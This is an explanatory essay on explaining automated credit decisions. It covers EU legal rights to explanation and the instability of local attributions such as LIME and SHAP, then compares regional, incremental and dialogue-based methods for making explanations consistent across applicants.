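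The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The judges suggested that in a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. They also rejected a blanket exception for trade secrets. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

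A list of Shapley values may fall short of this standard. If the pass mark is 48, the applicant who scored 20 might take her Shapley value of −25 for debt to mean that without the debt she would have scored 45 and still failed. She would actually have scored 50 and passed. The LIME line with the narrow neighbourhood predicts 49.1, which is correctly above the pass mark. The lender could also run the model on her file with the debt corrected and tell her the result, without an attribution. Any of these explanations would need to reflect the procedure "actually applied", which rules out a surrogate that fits the model badly.

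Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 86*) adds a further right to an explanation. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". A local attribution could supply some of those elements, but it would not show the applicant whether a loan officer had reviewed the score or could have overruled it. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the practical effect is likely to be limited because the GDPR already provides an equivalent right. Article 86 applies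 only where other EU law does not provide the same right.

As of December 2026, Article 86 appears to be in force. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, makes the Act generally applicable from 2 August 2026 and does not list the article among the exceptions. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the classification rules were postponed to December 2027, along with the documentation duty. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

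None of these laws expressly requires one customer's explanation to fit another's. In the Austrian case, an expert appointed by the national court proposed a similar requirement. Dun & Bradstreet would have to supply a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation she had received. The Court of Justice did not make such a list part of the right to an explanation.

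### How much local explanations vary

A customer who could make that comparison might find that very similar people had received different reasons. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a measure of this problem in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018). For an input x with explanation e(x), they look for the nearby input x′ that makes this ratio largest:

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

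A large ratio means a small change in the input can produce a large change in the explanation. Popular methods did poorly by this measure, and LIME and SHAP, which work by altering inputs, were less stable than methods that calculate the model's slope directly.

Part of the variation comes from random sampling. SHAP's formula requires the model's output for every combination of features, and 30 features have more than a billion combinations, so practical tools usually estimate the result from a sample unless the model's structure allows a shortcut. This is one reason two runs on the same credit application can differ, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* found in 2026. LIME gives distant copies little weight, which Ribeiro and colleagues thought made it fairly robust to sampling noise, but this weighting can also increase the random error. If only 500 of 5,000 copies are close enough to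 count, the random error in the line is about three times as large as if all 5,000 counted. For the same number of queries, a narrower neighbourhood makes the line more faithful to the model's behaviour near the applicant but less stable.

The analyst's choices cause further variation that more sampling cannot remove. In the examples above, a narrower neighbourhood changed the weight on debt from −25 to −29.1, and a different comparison group changed the main reason from income to credit history. Poyiadzi and colleagues showed in their experiment with the two crescents that the neighbourhood's size can reverse the sign of a feature's effect. An applicant who receives only a list of reasons cannot know which choices produced it.

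Different methods also disagree about the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists about what they regarded as disagreement and turned the answers into measures. One is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Others check whether those features also have the same order or the same sign. By the first measure, the two notices in the scorecard example have an agreement of one half for their top two reasons and zero for their top reason alone. Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four real data sets and found frequent disagreement. Many of the data scientists they asked resolved such conflicts with ad hoc rules, such as preferring a familiar method.

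An analyst who uses a faithfulness test to choose between explanations first has to choose the test, because the standard tests can disagree too, as Shanklin and colleagues showed. A lender can choose one based on the explanation's purpose. If the letter is meant to help the applicant reapply, the right test is whether correcting the stated factors changes the score as predicted. Without a stated purpose, a lender could run several methods and send whichever explanation was least embarrassing.

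### When a change in the explanation is faithful

Defenders of local explanations reply that some instability in explanations comes from the model itself. Suppose a lender's score stays at 70 while debt is below 40 percent of income, and falls by 2 points for each percentage point above that. An applicant at 39.9 percent has a slope of zero, and one at 40.1 percent has a slope of −2. Both slopes are exactly right, but Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio for this pair is 2 / 0.2 = 10, and it grows without limit as the two applicants approach the threshold from either side. To score well on their measure here, a tool would have to smooth over the threshold and misdescribe the model to both applicants.

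So a high ratio does not show whether the tool is at fault. For someone who can run the model, the easiest further check is to explain the same application several times. The model and the input are the same each time, so any difference must come from the tool, and drawing more samples should shrink it. If two applicants' explanations still differ once the random variation is small, the cause is either the model or a systematic feature of the method.

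Exchanging two applicants' explanations helps to show whether the model behaves differently around each of them. The lender uses the line fitted around applicant X to predict the model's scores for inputs around applicant Y, then compares its errors with those of Y's own line. Suppose X has 38 percent debt and Y has 42 percent. For someone at 44 percent, X's line predicts a score of 70, but the model gives 62, as Y's line correctly predicts. The model behaves differently around Y, so the two explanations should differ.

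Now suppose that X and Y have debts of 50 and 51 percent, and that monthly repayments rise in step with debt. One applicant's explanation puts all the weight on debt, and the other's divides it between debt and repayments. Both lines predict the scores around both applicants equally well, so the difference comes from the tool's choice of line and not from a change in the model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* reports the same pattern in LIME. The lender could try to find out which feature the model uses by varying debt and repayments separately, but this means testing the model on applicants who could not exist.

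Both lines might also predict the scores poorly, even near their own applicants. Then both explanations are unfaithful, and the lender should try a smaller neighbourhood or another kind of explanation. Because these checks only compare an explanation with the model's outputs, they cannot confirm that a tool has found the features the model uses. That requires test models whose local behaviour the researchers already know.

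An applicant who has only her own letter and her brother's cannot do any of this, but the lender can. When the lender finds a real threshold, it can state it in the letter: "above 40 percent of income, each additional point of debt lowers your score by 2". This is as accurate for her as the slope alone, and it also explains why her brother's letter didn't mention debt, since his is 38 percent of his income.

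## The case for explaining a model region by region

The lender's third option is to divide its applicants into a few groups and explain the model separately for each. The number of groups can range from one, which gives a global explanation, to one per applicant, which gives a set of local explanations. The two-part rule in the earlier example used two groups, established accounts and new ones, and was exact for both.

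A regional explanation includes the conditions under which it applies, as in "for accounts opened in the past month, higher activity lowers the score". An applicant who reads this can tell whether it applies to her.

Some regions describe a decision better than others. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) scores a region A by multiplying the share of inputs inside A that get a given output, such as approval, by the share of inputs outside A that do not. A score of 1 means the model approves everyone in A and nobody else. In the account example, the region "activity above average" scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Adding "and the account is established" raises the score to 1 × 0.91 = 0.91. The score stays below 1 because the lender also approves new accounts with low activity, which lie outside the region.

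An analyst can look for regions from the top down, by splitting the whole set of inputs, or from the bottom up, by combining local explanations.

### Splitting until the explanations agree

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) splits the inputs into regions where otherwise conflicting explanation methods agree. The methods conflict partly because features interact. A "pure" measure of a feature's effect averages over other applicants' values for the remaining features, as a partial dependence curve does. A "full" measure keeps the applicant's own values for those features, so it includes every interaction. Shapley values fall in between because they divide each interaction among the features involved. All three measures agree if no features interact.

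Their toy model is f = 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The pure effect of x₁ is zero because the positive and negative cases cancel. Its full effect is 3x₁ for an instance with x₂ = 1 and −3x₁ for an instance with x₂ = −1. After a split on x₂, both measures give 3x₁ in the region where x₂ = 1 and −3x₁ in the region where x₂ = −1.

GRANITE measures the disagreement between two explanations φ and ψ in a region Ω as

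R(Ω) = average over the inputs in Ω of Σ (φᵢ − ψᵢ)²

where the sum runs over the features and both explanations use only data from Ω. (Absolute differences also work.) The algorithm tries a number of cut-off points on every feature, keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement, and repeats the process within each part. It stops at a set depth or when a region would contain too few cases, and then undoes splits that achieved little.

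In the account example, the disagreement between pure and full effects is 0.24 over all applicants. A split on account age reduces it to zero, while a split at average activity leaves 0.06 in each half. The algorithm would so choose account age and recover the two-part rule.

Correlated features are the other cause of conflict. Some methods consider only realistic combinations of values, while others, like partial dependence, also use impossible ones. GRANITE can instead search for regions where the features are nearly independent, so this difference has little effect.

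Herbinger and colleagues tried the method on models that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from ten features. One set of regions separated working days from other days. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, and a single average curve would blur this difference. With two regions, 26 to 30 percent of the original disagreement between pure and full local effects remained, depending on the model. This fell to 10 to 12 percent with up to four regions and 3 or 4 percent with up to eight. With up to eight regions, 11 to 16 percent of the disagreement caused by correlation remained.

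When pure and full effects agree, the average curve for a region closely matches what the feature does for each member, so their agreement is also evidence of faithfulness. But the method works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends. Herbinger and colleagues concede that smooth changes may require many regions. The method can use fewer regions if it leaves interactions between pairs of features in place, but the reader then has to interpret a joint chart of hour and temperature instead of two simple curves.

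### Grouping cases by the features that matter

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, group cases according to which features matter for them. Their method, R-LOCO, compares the prediction for each case with the best prediction possible without feature j. In its simplest form the importance of the feature is

Δⱼ(x) = (f(x) − f₋ⱼ(x))²

where f₋ⱼ is the prediction without feature j. Every case gets a list of these numbers, one per feature. A clustering algorithm groups cases with similar lists, and the average list in each cluster becomes the explanation for all its members. A new case joins the cluster whose members are closest to it.

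Amoukou and Brunel wanted to show that LIME and Shapley values can name the wrong features even with independent features and exact calculations. They built models whose locally important features they knew in advance. The simplest has six features, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1:

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0, and x₃ + x₄ if x₆ > 0

A lending model might use income and savings to score established customers, and rent payments and phone bills to score new ones, with half the customers in each group. An established customer's phone bills have no effect on her score, but their Shapley value is generally not zero. The calculation sets features to her values one at a time and averages over every order. In half of the orders, it sets phone bills before account age, when she still has an even chance of counting as new. Her phone bills are therefore credited with a quarter of their difference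 from the average, and her income with three quarters. If her income is 0.2 above average and her phone bills are 0.8 above, their Shapley values are 0.15 and 0.20, so the irrelevant feature ranks higher.

This does not break Shapley's rule that a feature with no effect gets zero, because phone bills do affect other customers' scores. But a letter to her that cited phone bills would name a factor that did not affect the decision about her, even though a defender could say that Shapley values explain why she differs from the average customer, who is a mixture of the two groups.

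The table shows the percentage of the truly important local features that each method ranked at the top. The test ignored the sign of each attribution and left out the features that define the regions.

| Method | Two linear rules, 6 features | Two curved rules, 10 features | Interacting features, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97 | 86 | 67 |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100 | 100 | 94 |
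| One global ranking | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| LIME | 53 | 43 | 44 |
| Shapley values | 41 | 30 | 44 |

The 41 percent figure for Shapley values is surprisingly low. In the six-feature model, exact Shapley values put weights of three quarters on the right features and one quarter on the wrong ones, so they should rank the right features on top about 80 percent of the time. The test is therefore better evidence that the fault exists than of how often it occurs. LIME's result also depends on its neighbourhood. In the six-feature model, a line fitted only to customers on the same side of the switch would be exact, so LIME goes wrong there because it mixes customers from both sides.

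R-LOCO depends heavily on finding the right regions, as the gap between its two rows shows. Amoukou and Brunel also give an example where it cannot find them, in which f = x₂ when x₁ is positive and f = −x₂ when x₁ is negative. Squaring removes the sign, so the importance lists look the same for positive and negative x₁. The account example has this form if half the accounts are new. Adding the signed difference f(x) − f₋ⱼ(x) to each list solves the problem. Even then, R-LOCO's importance scores measure only how much a feature matters, and a refused applicant would want to know whether it helped or hurt.

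On real data, where the true local features are unknown, the methods were compared by hiding the features each ranked highest and measuring how much a model's predictions got worse. R-LOCO did best on a diabetes data set. On California housing data, it was best for the top three features, but a method that splits the inputs with a tree was slightly better for the rest.

### Building regions from local explanations

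A lender that already has thousands of local explanations can start from those instead. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi et al., 2018) proposed this "local-first" approach, and *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti et al., 2021) developed it for rule-based explanations, such as "refuse if debt is above 40 percent and the history is under two years".

GLocalX starts with one rule per explained decision and repeatedly merges rules that cover similar records and express the same conditions. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes the aim as finding the smallest set of rules that are both general and accurate. The abstract of *GLocalX* reports that the resulting small models accurately emulated several larger ones and matched the best methods that build a global explanation directly.

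Merging has to generalise beyond the cases already explained, so a merged rule can cover too many cases. *CFIRE* (2025) limits this risk by finding combinations of features that recur in the local explanations, then drawing the smallest box around the training examples that share them. If the refused applicants in a group had debts of 42, 47 and 55 percent, the rule would run from 42 to 55. It would not cover an applicant at 60 percent, although the model would probably refuse her too.

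Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, select local explanations without merging them. They had noticed that a line fitted around one case often works for many others, which makes most of a large collection redundant. Their procedure usually starts with 500 local models and records the error of each one on every case. A set S of chosen models covers a case if at least one of them has an error of no more than ε there:

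C(S, ε) = share of cases x for which the smallest error of any model in S is at most ε

The algorithm adds one model at a time, always the one that improves the set most. Seppäläinen and colleagues recommend an objective that weights coverage and the reduction in average error equally. Checking every possible set would take too long, but this step-by-step method always achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible objective value, and in their tests it came close to the best.

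The ExplainReduce experiments covered twelve data sets. On many of them, five models reproduced the explained model's outputs on new cases about as accurately as all 500. Instability was defined as the error of the model chosen for one case when applied to that case's five nearest neighbours. On data from a gas turbine, small sets of models had about the same coverage and instability as the full collection. On a data set about people's incomes, ExplainReduce was roughly as accurate as GLocalX but took seconds, compared with hundreds or thousands of seconds for GLocalX.

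Coverage is measured using whichever chosen model fits each case best, but an applicant who holds five formulas does not know which one that is. Seppäläinen and colleagues gave each new case the formula of the most similar training case, which an applicant could not do on their own. The cases that share a formula also need not form a continuous region, so there may be no short description of them. On the income data, a single global line predicted the model's outputs for new cases better than even the full local collections did, although its error was small enough for only about 60 percent of cases.

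A formula can also cover a case for the wrong reason. In the account example, an established customer with x₁ = 0.05 scores 0.05, and the formula for new accounts gives −0.05. With a tolerance of 0.1, the customer counts as covered, although the formula has the wrong slope and predicts a refusal.

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, measure how much people can really conclude from a collection of local explanations. They studied a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, using SHAP to give each word an attribution. One explanation gave the word "memorable" an attribution of 0.48. A reader might conclude that any word more positive than "memorable" has an attribution between 0.48 and 1. Zhou and colleagues evaluate such a rule with three measures:

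- Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies.
- Validity is how often the attributions of those words fall in the stated range.
- Sharpness is 1 minus the chance that the attribution of a random word falls in the range, so a vague rule scores low.

The "memorable" rule has a coverage of 1.6 percent, a sharpness of 99.8 percent and a validity of only 3.1 percent, so it is precise but nearly always wrong. Widening the range to between −0.01 and 1 raises validity to 90.4 percent but reduces sharpness to 28.6 percent. A reader then learns little more from the rule than that positive words rarely count against a positive verdict.

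Zhou and colleagues then wrote nine rules in about three hours that together covered every word. On new sentences, the rules had a validity of 89.4 percent and a sharpness of 26.2 percent. A random word's attribution would have fallen within the stated range about 74 percent of the time anyway, so the rules conveyed fairly little. Giving each word its own range did not help much, because it required more than 500 rules and similar words had very different ranges.

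A lender could evaluate its regional accounts in the same way. A rule such as "For applicants who rent, debt lowers the score by 10 to 30 points" is useful only if it is usually true and debt has a different effect for other applicants. These measures compare the rule with the local explanations, not with the model, so if SHAP assigns importance to an irrelevant feature, a perfectly valid summary will repeat the error.

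### A base account with a few exceptions

Most of these methods explain each region independently, so a model split into three regions leaves the reader with three unrelated explanations to learn. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) reduce this burden in *Incremental XAI* by explaining typical cases first and then stating only what changes for the rest. They compare this to teaching students Newton's mechanics before relativity.

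Their main example is a random forest that predicts house prices in King County, in the US state of Washington. Each explanation is a linear formula that multiplies every feature by a factor and adds the results. A tree algorithm split the houses at 2,500 square feet of living area because two separate lines fitted best with the boundary there. Smaller houses were the majority, so they became the typical cases. The tutorial for one of the user studies gives these factors:

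| | All houses | Added for houses of 2,500 sq ft or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each bathroom | +$25,000 | no change |
| Each 1,000 sq ft of living area | +$95,000 | +$120,000 |
| Each step in building grade | +$140,000 | no change |
| Each year of age | +$3,100 | +$760 |
| Fixed adjustment | −$917,000 | −$371,000 |

Two independent formulas would require ten numbers, and this account requires eight. To find the factors, Bo and colleagues minimise

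Σ (g(x) − f(x))² + λ × Σ |Δwᵣ|

The first sum adds up the squared differences between the explanation g and the model f over the training houses. The second adds up the sizes of the changes Δwᵣ between the two groups, including the change in the fixed adjustment. Because every change adds to the total, the method sets a change to zero unless it improves the fit enough. A larger λ leaves fewer changes to remember but makes the explanation less faithful.

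Bo and colleagues compared the explanations with the model's predictions. The table gives the average error in thousands of dollars.

| Explanation | All houses | Under 2,500 sq ft | 2,500 sq ft or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global formula | 68.4 | 54.3 | 107.0 |
| Incremental | 53.8 | 41.3 | 87.7 |
| Separate formula for each region | 48.5 | 35.1 | 85.1 |
| Local (LIME) | 32.4 | 26.9 | 47.0 |

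The incremental explanation reduced the global formula's error by 21 percent, while fitting a new line around each house reduced it by 53 percent. Sharing factors between the regions increased the error by about $5,000. The global formula was least accurate for large houses, and adding a single exception removed only a small part of that error. The incremental explanation's error for these houses was still $87,700, almost twice that of the local lines. On data about heart disease and fuel consumption, the incremental explanations were almost as faithful as separate regional ones.

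### How people used the incremental explanations

Bo and colleagues first watched 14 university students use the explanations and think aloud. Each student started with the global formula and then tried one to three of the other types, using each type to estimate the model's price for three houses. Most preferred factors that varied with the type of house, because they found it unrealistic for a bathroom to add the same amount to every house. One preferred fixed factors because they seemed closer to how people think. Several expected the incremental version to be easier to remember, but another found the extra addition time-consuming. The experimenters did not report how accurate the estimates were, because they had helped the students.

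The main study was a controlled experiment with 160 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one of the four types of explanation. For each of 30 houses, participants estimated the model's price from the features alone, estimated it again with the explanation in view, and then saw the model's actual price. At the end they tried to recall the factors.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to estimate a price without the explanation in view | 46.8 seconds with global or incremental training, 55.7 with separate regional or local |
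| Average error with the explanation in view | $145,100 for global, $66,000 for the other three together |
| Average error without it | $270,100 for global, $172,600 for the other three together |

For large houses, people who had learned either regional version also did about $105,000 better without the explanation than people who had seen local explanations. Local explanations had helped while they were on the screen, but people had trouble applying them to other houses.

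The results for memory were weaker. Participants recalled most factors about equally well with every type of explanation. The incremental group remembered the fixed adjustment more accurately than the global and local groups, by $456,000, but not significantly more accurately than the group with separate regional formulas. Dividing the houses into two regions clearly helped people predict the model's outputs, but the experiment did not show that presenting the second region as a set of changes made that region easier to remember. The incremental group was faster than the group with separate formulas and about equally accurate. Participants rated all four types of explanation as similarly helpful.

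The study's design limits these results in two ways. Another 336 people failed the screening questions, which tested whether they could read the explanations, so the results apply only to the third of recruits who passed. Half of the test houses were large, but the errors in the earlier table imply that only about 27 percent of houses in the data were. The global formula is worst for large houses, so the benefit of regions would be smaller on an ordinary sample.

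### Who draws the boundaries

Even when an algorithm chooses the boundaries, somebody has to choose what it optimises. When Herbinger and colleagues used GRANITE to reduce interactions in the bicycle data, it split on working day and hour. When they used it to reduce the effect of correlated features, it split on hour and temperature. Each set of regions suits its purpose, but a reader who sees only one might mistake it for a natural division in the model.

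Moving the boundary can also change the explanation. Bo and colleagues refitted the factors with the boundary at a range of house sizes. With the boundary below 1,800 square feet, the method gave all houses the same price per square foot. With the boundary at 2,500, each additional square foot added more than twice as much to the price of a large house as to a small one. A lender free to choose its boundaries could place them so that averaging hides an awkward pattern. Publishing each region's error or letting an auditor move the boundaries would make this harder to hide.

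Some methods produce regions that are hard to describe. R-LOCO assigns people to clusters by distance, which can't be explained in a letter. Amoukou and Brunel trained a small decision tree to predict the clusters, and in the six-feature model it correctly split first on the sign of x₆. But the tree is itself a surrogate, so it may put some people in the wrong region.

### Cases next to a boundary

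Regional explanations, like local ones, may differ for two nearly identical people because the model's behavior changes between them. In the lending example, the model applies opposite rules to an account that is 30 days old and one that is 32 days old.

In other cases only the explanation changes. Consider a 30-year-old house that grows from just under 2,500 square feet to exactly 2,500. According to the table of factors, the larger area adds 2.5 × $120,000 = $300,000, the age adds about $23,000, and the fixed adjustment subtracts $371,000. A very slight increase in size therefore lowers the explained price by about $48,000. The loss function allows this because it does not require the two formulas to meet at the boundary. The analyst could add that requirement, but the explanation would then fit the model less well. For the formulas to meet for every possible house, only the factor for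 living area could change at the boundary, and the fixed adjustment would have to change by exactly −$300,000.

The lender can tell the two situations apart by running the model on both sides of the boundary. If the score barely changes, the jump comes from the explanation, and the letter could say that the two accounts blend into each other near the boundary. R-LOCO has a related difficulty with cases equally close to two clusters and sets them aside as "undecidable". Amoukou and Brunel also show that the error in a cluster's explanation grows in proportion to the share of its cases that come from a neighbouring region.

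### How many regions and features a reader can manage

The number of regions matters less to an applicant than to an auditor. An applicant needs only the explanation for her own region and a clear statement of who belongs to it, while an auditor has to read the explanations for every region. With eight regions and ten features, separate linear formulas contain 80 coefficients, plus the intercepts and the region boundaries. Listing only the changes from the first region's coefficients would shorten this list if most coefficients stay the same across regions, but not otherwise.

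The user experiment tested only two regions, so it does not show how many regions people can learn. It also used only four features, which Bo and colleagues selected from 22 to keep the task manageable. They note that real applications could involve about 100 features, and that people may be unable to learn many of them in a short session. ExplainReduce worked on larger data sets, including a spam data set with 57 features. But if each of five formulas used all 57, the reader would face 285 factors. A few regions may describe such a model accurately and still be too much for anyone to remember.

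The number of regions can also grow quickly as features are added. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts about an applicant each reverse the effect of one other feature, as account age reverses the effect of activity. A separate linear formula for every combination would require 1,024 regions. A base explanation with ten exceptions would give the same information in eleven lines, if more than one exception could apply to the same person. Bo and colleagues tested an explanation with only one exception, so it is unknown how well people could combine several.

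## The case for settling coherence through dialogue

The lender's fourth option is to explain each decision locally and deal with contradictions when someone points them out. Suppose an applicant refused for high debt learns that the lender approved her brother, whose debt is higher. She asks why, and the lender replies that her brother has banked there for ten years. The lender has reconciled the two decisions without describing the whole model.

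### Why people accept one another's explanations

In an article for Warwick Business School, Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers defend this option by pointing out that people are black boxes too. A human brain has around 100 billion neurons, they write, and nobody can inspect the workings of another person's brain. People cannot observe the workings of their own brains either. They often invent plausible reasons for their choices afterwards without realising it, which psychologists call confabulation.

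Yet people explain themselves well enough to cooperate. Chater and Myers think this works because listeners test the reasons they hear. Listeners ask what the speaker would do if the facts were different, and they object when a reason conflicts with one the speaker gave earlier. Chater and Myers want users to question AI systems in the same way throughout their use, not only in safety tests before release. TANGO, an EU research project that Chater works on, has adopted the idea and includes credit lending among its applications. According to CORDIS's *It takes two to tango*, the project aims for systems that defend their decisions in continuing exchanges with people, without having to reveal all their inner workings.

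Peter Norvig, as Google's research director, drew the opposite conclusion from the same psychology. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* reports his argument that asking people for their reasons doesn't reveal how they decided, so explanations from machines may not be worth much either. His argument is a good objection to treating an explanation as a record of what happened inside the system. Chater and Myers can accept it, because they value an explanation for the checks it makes possible.

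An explanation is a commitment about later cases, which makes checks possible. Dix and colleagues, who build on a 2024 preprint by Myers and Chater about "interactive explainability", give the example of a man who says he prefers sausages to poultry. His friends will expect him to choose sausages next time. If he chooses turkey, he owes them a reason. He could say that turkey is traditional at Christmas, as Dix suggests in *Cheat Mastermind and Explainable AI*. His original reason can be local, provided he can say where it stops applying.

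Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Talking Back*, apply this to hiring. A panel chooses one candidate for her PhD and many publications, and on another occasion chooses someone for industrial experience and large grants. Both reasons are acceptable, but a colleague can ask the panel to reconcile them, and can also ask whom it would choose if one candidate had the PhD and the other had the grants. This hypothetical is a better test than either original case because each reason now supports a different candidate.

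A lender using this method only needs to work out the exceptions that come up, but somebody has to notice them. An applicant who doesn't know anyone else's result has nothing to object to, unless the lender looks for contradictions itself.

### Conclusions that later information can withdraw

*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) makes this back-and-forth part of its definition of a successful explanation. Someone who hears an explanation forms a mental model, or hypothesis, of how the system works. The explanation succeeds if the system's later behaviour does not contradict that hypothesis. If a contradiction arises along the way, the person can revise the hypothesis and ask again, so the contradiction does not count as a failure.

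Many contradictions arise because people fill gaps in an explanation with guesses. In one of Jacovi and colleagues' examples, a classifier rates the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and a tool marks the words that mattered. One reader may assume that the classifier responds to national cuisines, and another that it responds to any kind of food. Replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" and then with "fish" would help show which reader is right. A letter that lists "debt" as the reason leaves a similar gap, because the word could mean total debt or debt relative to income. The applicant can find out which by asking what would happen if her income doubled and her debt stayed the same.

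Under this definition, an explanation is good enough if a sufficient search finds no contradiction, even if the explanation is incorrect. Jacovi and colleagues consider complete faithfulness unrealistic for an explanation that people can read, and they note that people accept explanations from each other without any guarantee. They leave it to society or regulators to decide how much searching is sufficient. That decision matters because an applicant who can compare her letter only with her brother's may be satisfied by a false explanation that a regulator with 10,000 files would refute.

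Paulino-Passos and Toni (2022), in *On Interactive Explanations as Non-Monotonic Reasoning*, work out what a listener may conclude from a series of explanations. They treat these inferences as non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can cancel a valid conclusion, unlike in classical logic. For example, someone who expects the man to choose sausages may drop that expectation on learning that it is Christmas.

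Their main example translates easily into lending. A lender approves an applicant who has €5,000 in savings and no other loans, and explains that it approves anyone with savings. It refuses a second applicant, who has €20,000 in savings and five other loans, and explains that it refuses anyone with more than €10,000 in savings and more than three loans. In classical logic the two rules contradict each other. But the first rule covers everyone the second does, so a listener can treat the narrower second rule as an exception that takes priority.

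This doesn't work for rules that only partly overlap. If the lender approves "anyone with savings" and refuses "anyone with more than three loans", neither rule is an exception to the other. Under the most cautious reading that Paulino-Passos and Toni define, a listener should draw no conclusion about an applicant who has both savings and four loans.

Paulino-Passos and Toni also suggest that an explanation should not overturn old expectations unless something unexpected has happened. Suppose the lender had approved the second applicant, as the first rule implied. It then explains that people with more than €10,000 in savings are approved if they have other loans and refused if they have none. A third person, with €20,000 in savings and no loans, had reason to expect approval and now has reason to expect refusal, although every decision so far has gone as expected. This violates a principle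 that logicians call cautious monotonicity. Paulino-Passos and Toni offer the principle as a hypothesis about what users want and leave it to others to test experimentally.

Exceptions can also be too easy to add. A lender that is allowed to answer every objection with a narrower rule never has to admit a contradiction. An exception is more credible if it correctly predicts the next few cases, and not only the one that prompted it.

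### Four ways to handle an earlier explanation

Dix and colleagues propose four strategies for a system whose new decision conflicts with an explanation it has already given. They report no experiments.

The simplest approach is to highlight the inconsistency. The system stores its past explanations, checks each new decision against them, and alerts the user to any conflict. A program called Frank already does something similar with the people who train it. If someone labels a new case differently from a very similar earlier one, Frank shows them the earlier case and prompts them to confirm the new label. A lender could run the same check on its model's decisions. The applicant would learn that her case is an exception, but not whether there is a good reason for it.

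The system can also explain the inconsistency. In the earlier example, the 40 percent rule that the lender gave X conflicted with its approval of Y, whose debt was 45 percent of income. Dix and colleagues suggest searching the training data for a case close to X, or between X and Y, that breaks the rule, such as a customer who repaid with debt at 43 percent of income. That customer shows that the rule has limits. But nine similar customers may have defaulted, and the example doesn't show that the model approved Y for the same reason that the customer repaid.

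Any such comparison depends on which cases count as close. Dix and colleagues propose using the explanation itself to measure distance:

d(X, Y) = Σ w_f × (X_f − Y_f)²

Here w_f is the importance that the explanation gives to feature f, so differences in important features count for more. If a lender leaves postcode out of its explanation, postcode gets a weight of zero, so applicants from different postcodes can still count as comparable and object if the lender treats them differently. But a lender that lists twenty factors as important can make almost everyone too different to compare.

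Another strategy is to constrain retraining so that the model stays consistent with past explanations. Dix and colleagues suggest adding artificial training examples close to X, in regions with little real data, and labelling them according to X's explanation. The model then learns to make decisions consistent with what the lender promised X. But because the lender has few real customers in those regions, it has little evidence that the promise was a good one.

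Dix compares this strategy to a variant of the board game Mastermind. In the normal game, one player hides a pattern of coloured pegs and scores the other player's guesses. In "Cheat Mastermind", which Dix imagined as a child, the hider may change the pattern during the game as long as the new one fits every score given so far.

The last strategy is to ensure consistency by using each past explanation as the decision rule for similar cases, so the system no longer consults the model for them.

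### The patch algorithm with two overlapping cases

Dix and colleagues call a stored explanation and its neighbourhood a patch. When a new case arrives, the algorithm looks for a patch that contains it. If it finds one, it applies that patch's rule and gives it as the explanation. If it finds none, it runs the original model, explains the result, and stores the explanation as a new patch.

Suppose a lender's model rejects applicants with debt above 40 percent of income and a credit history shorter than four years, and approves everyone else. Each patch covers applicants within 5 percentage points of debt and three years of credit history.

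Applicant A has 44 percent debt and a two-year history. No patches exist yet, so her application goes to the model, which refuses it. The explanation is "debt above 40 percent leads to refusal", and it now applies to anyone with debt of 39 to 49 percent and a history of up to five years.

Applicant B has 45 percent debt and a seven-year history, which puts him outside A's patch. The model approves him, and the explanation is "a history of at least four years leads to approval". His patch covers debt of 40 to 50 percent and histories of four to ten years.

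Applicant C has 43 percent debt and a five-year history, so she falls inside both patches.

| Applicant | Debt | Credit history | Patches that apply | Decision given | Model's own decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44% | 2 years | none | refuse | refuse |
| B | 45% | 7 years | none | approve | approve |
| C | 43% | 5 years | A's and B's | refuse under A's rule, approve under B's | approve |

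The basic algorithm doesn't specify which patch to use. If it takes the oldest, C's result depends on whether A or B applied first. Dix and colleagues say that the system needs either a rule for choosing between patches or an adjustment to their boundaries. Choosing the nearer case would work here. Measured in units of each patch's width, C's squared distance is 1.04 from A and 0.60 from B, so the system would approve her. The lender could also cut A's patch off at four years, but it would have to test the model throughout the patch to know where to cut. Even where two overlapping rules lead to the same decision, their reasons differ, so the boundaries still need adjusting.

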